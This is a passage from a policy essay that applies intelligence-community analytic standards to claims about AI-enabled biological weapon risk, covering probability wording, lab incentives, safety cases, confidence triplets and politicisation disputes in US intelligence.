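Another remedy is to use natural frequencies, which are counts out of a fixed total, as in the table's third column. Readers can easily see that 15 epidemics in 1,000 years is five times as many as three. The total should stay the same throughout a document, because "1 in 20,000" and "1 in 100" are harder to compare than "half an epidemic" and "100 epidemics" in 10,000 years.

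Writers should also give relative and absolute risk together, because an advocate will prefer the relative figure and a skeptic the absolute one. Going from 0.3 to 1.5 percent is a fivefold increase and also a rise of 1.2 percentage points, or 12 extra epidemics in 1,000 years. In GovAI's full report, the lone-attacker risk might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if AI enabled many more science graduates to make a virus and also plan an attack. That is an increase of nearly sevenfold, or 0.85 percentage points, which GovAI says would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by 0.0085 gives an implied average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, far above the 100,000-death threshold in the forecasting surveys.

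Even a relative risk depends on what the writer counts. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 5 percent of the internet group. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, slightly more than double. If attacks by untrained people made up 0.1 points of the original 0.3 and caused the whole increase, the risk of those attacks would have risen fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. A writer could truthfully report either multiple, so the writer has to specify which risk went up.

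### The rewritten claim

The judgments below show the form that the standards call for. The odds are examples chosen to fit the evidence above.

> **This is an illustration, and no agency or research group has made these judgments.** We estimate a 0.01 to 0.3 percent chance (1 to 30 in 10,000) that people with almost no laboratory experience will deliberately start an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. It is likely (55–80%) that AI accounts for less than half of that chance, compared with a world in which the same people had only the internet. We have low confidence in both judgments because they rest on widely differing forecasts and on laboratory evidence from 2025. AI models from mid-2025 probably (55–80%) gave such people some help with basic laboratory tasks beyond what the internet offered, but it is very unlikely (5–20%) that they doubled the success rate at a typical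 task. We have moderate confidence in these two judgments because they rest on one carefully run trial in which few people finished the work. If researchers repeated that trial with models from late 2026, it is unlikely (20–30%) that the share of people completing the core tasks would be at least 15 percentage points higher with AI than without it. We have low confidence in this judgment because we know of no such trial. We assume that the difficulty of laboratory work stops most untrained people. If that is wrong, our range for 2028 is probably too low. We also assume that safeguards on the strongest models keep working. If they fail, AI could account for more than half of the risk. There is a 20 to 30 percent chance that the 2025 trial found little benefit mainly because the models gave bad advice, and that newer models already give untrained people a large advantage. If a repeat trial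 found a gain of 15 points or more, we would at least double our range for 2028. A confirmed case of an untrained person doing comparable work with AI's help would also raise it. If a larger trial of newer models found no gain, we would lower it. This is our first judgment on the subject.

The ranges are in brackets, the format that worked best in the experiments on readers. The range of 20 to 30 percent is narrower than the official band for "unlikely", which is 20 to 45 percent.

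A critic can trace and dispute each figure. The top of the 2028 range is the forecasters' median estimate for all human-caused outbreaks before they saw the trial's results. It should be a generous upper limit, because the group in question accounts for only part of that total. The bottom is arbitrary. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters gave initial estimates below the range, and another quarter gave initial estimates well above it.

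The judgment about AI's share comes from the trial. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32. If the same were true of attacks, about a quarter of successful ones would depend on AI, because 0.32 is about a quarter of 1.32. AI would have to double the success rate to account for half. The calculation assumes that AI makes only the laboratory work easier, so anyone who thinks it also helps attackers plan should choose a larger share.

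The model's 85.5 percent probability that AI gave some help falls in the "very likely" band. The illustration uses "likely" instead because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and the main result pointed slightly the other way. The figure for doubling is a rough calculation from the model's interval. It assumes that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which gives about a 13 percent chance that the true effect is more than twofold.

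The threshold of 15 percentage points comes from the METR post, which gives it as an example of a gain that would help people understand what trials mean for biosecurity. The odds of reaching it are the most debatable numbers in the illustration. The forecasters' median of 7 percent for the AI group in a 2026 repeat supports odds below 20 percent. The illustration uses higher odds because forecasters had already underestimated AI's progress on the virology test and newer models give better advice.

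Critics could also challenge the assumption about laboratory work. Jia and colleagues argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. A skeptic and an advocate could have argued about the original sentence without noticing that they disagreed over how hard laboratory work is.

The illustration is far too long for a speech or a headline. A speaker could shorten it to two sentences:

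> There is well under a 1 percent chance that untrained attackers will start an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, and AI probably accounts for less than half of that chance. We have low confidence in these estimates because there is little evidence and AI models are changing quickly.

Some people would find this too reassuring for harm on such a scale. Under the standards, the writer should also explain what the event would mean for the reader, for instance by stating that 30 in 10,000 is the chance of at least 100,000 deaths. The writer should not raise the odds to make the warning stronger.

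The claim includes the judgment about newer models partly because nobody will be able to usefully check the one about 2028. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that would barely favour a forecast of 0.3 percent over one of 1.5 percent. A repeat of the trial could show within months whether the writer's view of AI's help was wrong. The first trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took a team of four more than a year.

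## Where do the standards not fit laboratories and advocates?

The invented author of the rewritten claim about 2028 was not selling a model or trying to pass a law. ICD 203 makes similar assumptions about intelligence analysts. Their salaries don't depend on their conclusions, colleagues at other agencies check their drafts, and officials decide what to do about their findings. Few people who make claims about AI and biological weapons work under those conditions, so parts of the standards suit them badly.

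### Laboratories

In government, collectors gather intelligence reports, analysts judge what the reports mean, and policymakers act. At an AI laboratory, the same company builds a model, chooses the tests, grades most of the answers and decides whether to release the model.

Money can bias a company's assessment of its own model in either direction. If the staff find the model safe, the company can release it sooner and with fewer filters, which cost money to run and annoy biologists with legitimate questions. But a finding of danger also suggests the model is powerful, which may impress investors, and it may help the company argue for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Readers can't correct for the bias by raising every company's estimate a little, because they don't know its direction.

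The American standards offer a partial remedy. ODNI wants analysts to tell readers about a source's motives and possible bias. A company could do the same for itself by stating in its system card who set each benchmark, who graded the answers, whether the graders work for the company and where they disagreed.

A company can make a threshold decision, as OpenAI did when it treated ChatGPT agent as High, without estimating a probability. The standards matter when the company explains what it believes about the danger.

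Governments also argue about where a judgment ends and a decision begins. At congressional hearings in March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, declined to say whether Iran had posed an imminent threat before the United States attacked it, replying that the president determines what counts as imminent. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Stops Judging, It Stops Mattering* (2026) objects that assessing capability, intent and timing is the analysts' job. Both positions have some merit, because "imminent" combines an estimate of timing with a view about when force is justified. A "High" rating for an AI model similarly combines an estimate of its ability with a decision to add safeguards.

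Laboratories also control part of the risk they describe. An analyst who estimates the chance that Sylvania will invade does not command Sylvania's army, but a company that calls the risk from its model low is partly promising to keep its safeguards working. It should therefore give one estimate for the case in which the safeguards hold and another for the case in which they fail. In an invented example, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.01 percent if the safeguards hold and 0.2 percent if they fail, and they have a 10 percent chance of failing. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.03 percent. A legislator deciding whether to require better safeguards needs to know that more than two-thirds of that risk comes from the case in which they fail.

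### Government evaluators

The standards best fit government evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test models for dangerous abilities. These evaluators sell no models, write largely for officials, and do not make companies' release decisions. ICD 203 lets agencies write supplementary standards for their own missions, and an evaluator could do the same by adopting the seven likelihood bands and adding a few for risks below 1 percent.

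Evaluators have their own incentives, though. Both bodies have depended largely on companies for access to models before release, and staff who publish a harsh judgment may worry about losing that access. The American centre also belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry, so its analysts could face pressure to give reassuring answers, much as intelligence analysts in 2002 knew which answer about Iraq would be unwelcome.

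### Advocates and skeptics

ICD 203 forbids analysts to shape an assessment for "advocacy of a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint". Advocacy groups can't follow this rule, because they exist to promote a viewpoint. But most of the directive is about honesty with evidence, and a group can argue for one side without making up evidence.

Advocates could adopt several of the rules without becoming neutral. They could specify the event, the actor and the year, and attach a range to any probability word. They could describe their sources and admit when three reports rely on the same virology test. They could also name the assumption their argument depends on. A skeptic who thinks the need for laboratory skill stops amateurs could do this as easily as an advocate who thinks it does not.

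The rule about alternatives is harder for laboratories and advocates to follow, because people who want a law passed rarely volunteer the best case against it. A legislator can get that case from the opposing witness instead, as long as both witnesses are talking about the same attackers and the same period.

Of all the intelligence standards, advocates should be most reluctant to adopt confidence levels. *The Trump administration's bias is polluting the integrity of the intelligence community*, an article from CERL, a centre for ethics and the rule of law, quotes the Steady State, a group of more than 340 former national security officials: "We judge with high confidence that the Executive Branch is actively weaponizing state institutions". That sentence has the form of an intelligence judgment, but no agency reviewed it, and it was part of a campaign. When people have chosen their evidence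 to support a conclusion, readers learn little more from "high confidence" than that those people believe it.

### Obstacles, and what people could do about them

Laboratories have no equivalent of ODNI's reviews or its ombuds, who must follow a professional code of independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality. They can hire outsiders for part of this work, as OpenAI did when SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra. But SecureBio examined the model, and nobody outside the company had the job of checking whether OpenAI's summary matched the evidence. A company could ask its outside testers whether they agree with its main judgment and publish their answers.

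The lack of an agreed reader is a subtler problem. An analyst writing for the president knows what the president has to decide, but a system card goes to regulators, customers, journalists, rivals and possibly attackers. Under ICD 203, accuracy includes making sure that the reader receives the message the analyst intended, which is difficult when the readers are so different. The best a writer can do is choose one reader for the first page, probably a legislator with no training in biology, and write the rest for specialists.

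A lifetime is too short to usefully score a forecast that an event has a 0.3 percent chance of happening each year. Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty with nuclear war, but they make many other forecasts that can be checked. A laboratory could do the same by predicting, before each release, how a model will score on a new test or whether outside experts will agree with its staff. If events that its staff called "very likely" happened only half the time, readers would know to distrust the phrase in its other forecasts. Accurate predictions would prove less, since someone who predicts test scores well may still predict attacks badly.

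Some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish, because a list of the tasks that a model did well could help an attacker. Intelligence analysts deal with this by describing a source's access and record without identifying it. CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) shows how much criticism this allows. The reviewers wrote that one important judgment depended on a single classified report, that other intelligence did not corroborate it, and that the assessment's authors should have been clearer about the uncertainty over how the CIA got the information. They did not reveal how it did. A laboratory could write something similar:

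> Three virologists from outside the company graded ten answers, judged two of them dangerous, and disagreed about another. We are withholding the questions because they would show an attacker where to start, but a government evaluator has read them.

The last clause matters, because otherwise the reader has only the company's word.

People also object that numbers make guesses look more precise than they are. The objection is stronger for a laboratory than for an intelligence agency, because readers may assume that the laboratory's engineers calculated the figure. Giving a range helps, and so does saying where the number came from, such as "the median of nine employees' guesses".

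### What the law asks for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must include the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of certain harms, including more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. As signed, it sets no probability scale and prescribes no wording for uncertainty, so a company may call such a risk "low" without giving a probability range.

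The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer "we cannot rule out" to "1 to 30 in 10,000", because a vague statement is harder to prove false. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which should protect an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong. The act also reduces two other obstacles. Companies may remove details from published documents for reasons such as public safety, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those reasons allow. They must also give certain employees an internal channel for reporting dangers anonymously.

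The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the intelligence standards. Signing is voluntary, but the 2025 text requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and report to the EU's AI Office, which gives them a definite reader. They may express the estimate in numbers or words, as a risk score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. The code sets no common scale for likelihood, so two companies could use "low" for risks that differ a hundredfold.

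### Confidence in a safety case

Engineers can also justify a release decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined how confident a developer can be in such an argument. Their example claim, that releasing an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, depends on two narrower claims: that the system, even without safeguards, would not help attackers who use conventional methods, and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack.

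This is an "inability" argument, because it depends on what the system cannot do. A "control" argument is that the system has the ability but something stops it from causing harm. Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold is close to an inability argument, while a case for releasing Fable 5 with its biology filters would be a control argument.

Barrett and colleagues used a method called Assurance 2.0. The developer first checks that the conclusion follows from the steps. Challengers, including some from outside the company, then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a step. The developer resolves as many doubts as it can, gives each step a probability and combines these into one probability for the main claim.

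That figure expresses a different kind of confidence from the intelligence agencies' grades. Barrett and colleagues compare it to the confidence of a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been wrong about sunny days one time in 20. The forecaster can say that it will probably be sunny and add, "I am 95% confident in the forecast", whereas an intelligence analyst would have to choose between high, moderate and low confidence. The forecaster can calculate the 95 percent from past forecasts. No laboratory has such a record for biological weapons, so its figure would be its own estimate of how reliable its judgment is.

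The researchers then calculated how confident a developer would have to be in each part of a seven-part fragment of the cyber argument, all of which had to be true. To be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, a developer would need 99.3 percent confidence in every part. The rest of the table applies their two methods to lower figures. The first multiplies the probabilities together, assuming that the parts are independent. The second adds up the doubts, so seven doubts of 5 percent become 35 percent, which leaves at least 65 percent confidence in the conclusion even if the parts are connected.

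| Confidence in each of seven parts | Conclusion, by multiplying | Conclusion, by adding doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 80% | 21% | No assurance |

Layering therefore weakens reassuring conclusions as well as alarming ones. Independent arguments for the same conclusion, by contrast, strengthen it. If two arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent. Two virology tests with similar questions would not be independent enough for this calculation.

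Barrett and colleagues doubted that developers could reach 99.3 percent confidence on steps that involve predicting the future. To make the estimates repeatable, they had language models act as a panel of experts who revise their answers over several rounds. Other people can rerun that procedure, unlike a private meeting of company staff, but repeatable estimates can still be wrong. The researchers concluded that confidence was difficult to quantify, and that much of the benefit came from searching for doubts.

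Carmakers and aircraft software engineers have standards that specify how much checking a given level of danger requires. Barrett and colleagues knew of no such guidelines for confidence in frontier AI. Safety cases suit a laboratory's release decision better than ICD 203 does, because they end in a decision. They are less useful to a legislator, since a claim of "no unacceptable risk" lets the company decide what is acceptable. The researchers describe a claim that would serve legislators better, that the probability of more than a stated number of deaths is at most a stated percentage.

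### Confidence triplets

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability is the wrong format for risks that people know little about. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Lohn asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank.

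- One side in six is certain to have a star. Lohn calls this figure, 17 percent, the Belief in a star.
- Up to four sides could have one. The Plausibility of a star is therefore 67 percent.
- One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 33 percent.

An expert can convey all this with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the die, the numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. The probability leaves out ignorance and is the first number divided by the sum of the first two.

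Lohn applied this to a study in which people worried about AI estimated a 25 percent chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100, while skeptics estimated 0.1 percent. The 25 percent could mean several things.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | What the expert would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | I know enough to give odds of one in four |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | I have almost no evidence either way |
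| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | I have some evidence for it and none against |

The first two triplets give a probability of 25 percent under Lohn's formula. The third does not. It represents someone who uses the word "probability" for what Lohn calls Belief. The two groups could have equally strong evidence for catastrophe and differ only about the evidence against it.

The format's third number takes the place of a confidence level, which would have helped with the judgment on Iraq and smallpox. "Even" odds could mean [0.5, 0.5, 0] or, given how little evidence the agencies had, something like [0.05, 0.05, 0.9].

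The method becomes fragile when it combines experts. Suppose one expert is 15 percent certain of a catastrophe and another is 20 percent certain. If the rest of each expert's triplet is ignorance, the chance that neither has good evidence is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 percent, so their combined Belief is 32 percent. If the rest is certainty that nothing will happen, they agree on catastrophe only 0.15 × 0.20, or 3 percent, of the time and contradict each other 29 percent of the time. One rule counts the contradictions as ignorance and leaves Belief at 3 percent. Another discards them and gets 4.2 percent. The same two estimates can thus produce a Belief from 3 to 32 percent, depending on what the analyst assumes.

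These rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a different calculation that works roughly like an average. Most forecasts of AI-enabled attacks would need this second calculation because the forecasters rely on the same few studies. Counting each forecaster as new evidence would repeat the mistake analysts made with Curveball.

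Lohn admits that the competing rules can give strange results, and that an expert's triplet is as much a guess as an expert's probability. Lohn suggests that the large Plausibility figures could lead to more aggressive policy. An advocate could truthfully say that extinction is "99.7 percent plausible" on almost no evidence, and many listeners would take this for a probability.

Triplets are therefore a poor format for public statements, but Lohn's simplest proposal needs no mathematics. It is that when experts give a probability, legislators should also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it. A witness who answers both questions has given most of the information that a confidence level is meant to convey.

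### How the agencies have kept their own rules

In *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, Zulauf, a former ODNI ombuds, describes always wearing a card with the analytic standards on a lanyard and asks colleagues, "do we all pay attention to them?" Disputes in 2025 and 2026 suggest that written standards depend heavily on the people in charge.

The first dispute was about the assessment that Russia interfered in the 2016 election. In May 2025 John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, ordered the review that criticised the assessment's use of a single report. The reviewers found most of the tradecraft robust, and the assessment drew on 173 reports from three agencies. They objected mainly to the judgment that Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win, and thought the National Security Agency's "moderate" confidence fitted the standards better than the "high" confidence of the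 CIA and the FBI. A senior CIA officer said of an important clause in the single report that "five people read it five ways".

The assessment had other faults that the Iraq estimate shared. The CIA's drafters had less than a week to write it, and they left out credible reports that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. The agency heads shut out the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had been the most careful agency on Iraq's nuclear program. They also attached a summary of the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified allegations about Trump, over the drafters' objections. ICD 203 had by then been in force for nine years. The drafters nevertheless consistently said that nobody had pressed them to reach a particular conclusion.

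Ratcliffe blamed the former agency heads, who he said had "created a politically charged environment" (CIA (2025)). Gabbard went much further in ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025), where she released a report by Republican staff of the House Intelligence Committee and alleged a "treasonous conspiracy" led by President Obama. According to Pentchoukov (2025), the committee found most of the assessment's judgments sound but thought the one about Putin's preference broke six analytic standards.

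The CIA's reviewers and the House staff, applying the same directive, identified the same weak judgment. Neither finding establishes a conspiracy, since a rushed process and overconfident leaders would explain the same faults. O'Neill (2025), a retired CIA executive, argues in *Tulsi Gabbard abandoned intelligence standards with Obama 'treason' allegation* that the House report would itself fail ICD 203 because it lacks alternative explanations and clear confidence levels. The academic article *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* notes that the directive assumes people can apply its standards consistently. In this case the CIA's reviewers and the House staff mostly agreed on the fault but disagreed bitterly about what it meant.

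The second dispute was about Venezuela. Early in 2025, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether the Venezuelan government was directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. The council concluded that it was not, which undercut the administration's legal case for deporting Venezuelans. According to *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee 2026), Gabbard's chief of staff pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding, and Gabbard removed him when he refused. Her office said that he and a second official she dismissed had opposed Trump, and that she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Curlee, a former CIA analyst, was the White House official who passed on the original request. She later said that the administration fired her in 2025 for being transgender. Both her dismissal and her closeness to the events bear on how much weight to give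 her account.

Both sides have cited the standards. When Ratcliffe withdrew or revised 19 reports in February 2026, he said there was "absolutely no room for bias in our work" (CIA (2026)). The three reports the agency released were about women in white extremist movements, LGBT activists in the Middle East and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, replied that intelligence professionals should make such judgments, not a board of political appointees (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026)). Curlee accepts that Ratcliffe's review of the Russia assessment found real problems, but she objects to the punishments that accompanied it, including the loss of security clearances and a criminal investigation of a former director.

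Al Jazeera, summarising an article in *The Atlantic*, reports that in the CIA ombuds's annual survey more analysts than before thought political pressure was affecting their work, though most were still satisfied with how their immediate managers protected that work. The survey is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check the numbers. *Little lily pads* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites two former officials and a current one who said that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that contradict the White House. The CIA told reporters that it remains committed to independent analysis. A US official said that Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in August 2026, values the council that Gabbard had not used.

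Curlee argues that ICD 203 binds analysts but not the leaders who can suppress their work. She wants Congress to put the standards into law and give the ombuds the protections of an inspector general. She also wants directors who recall or substantially revise a report to give written reasons and preserve any dissents.

The standards would have the same weakness at a laboratory, because they would bind the staff who write the risk assessment but not the executive who edits its summary. The laboratory could publish its evaluators' judgment whenever an executive overruled it, much as the classified version of the 2002 Iraq estimate included the State Department's dissent.
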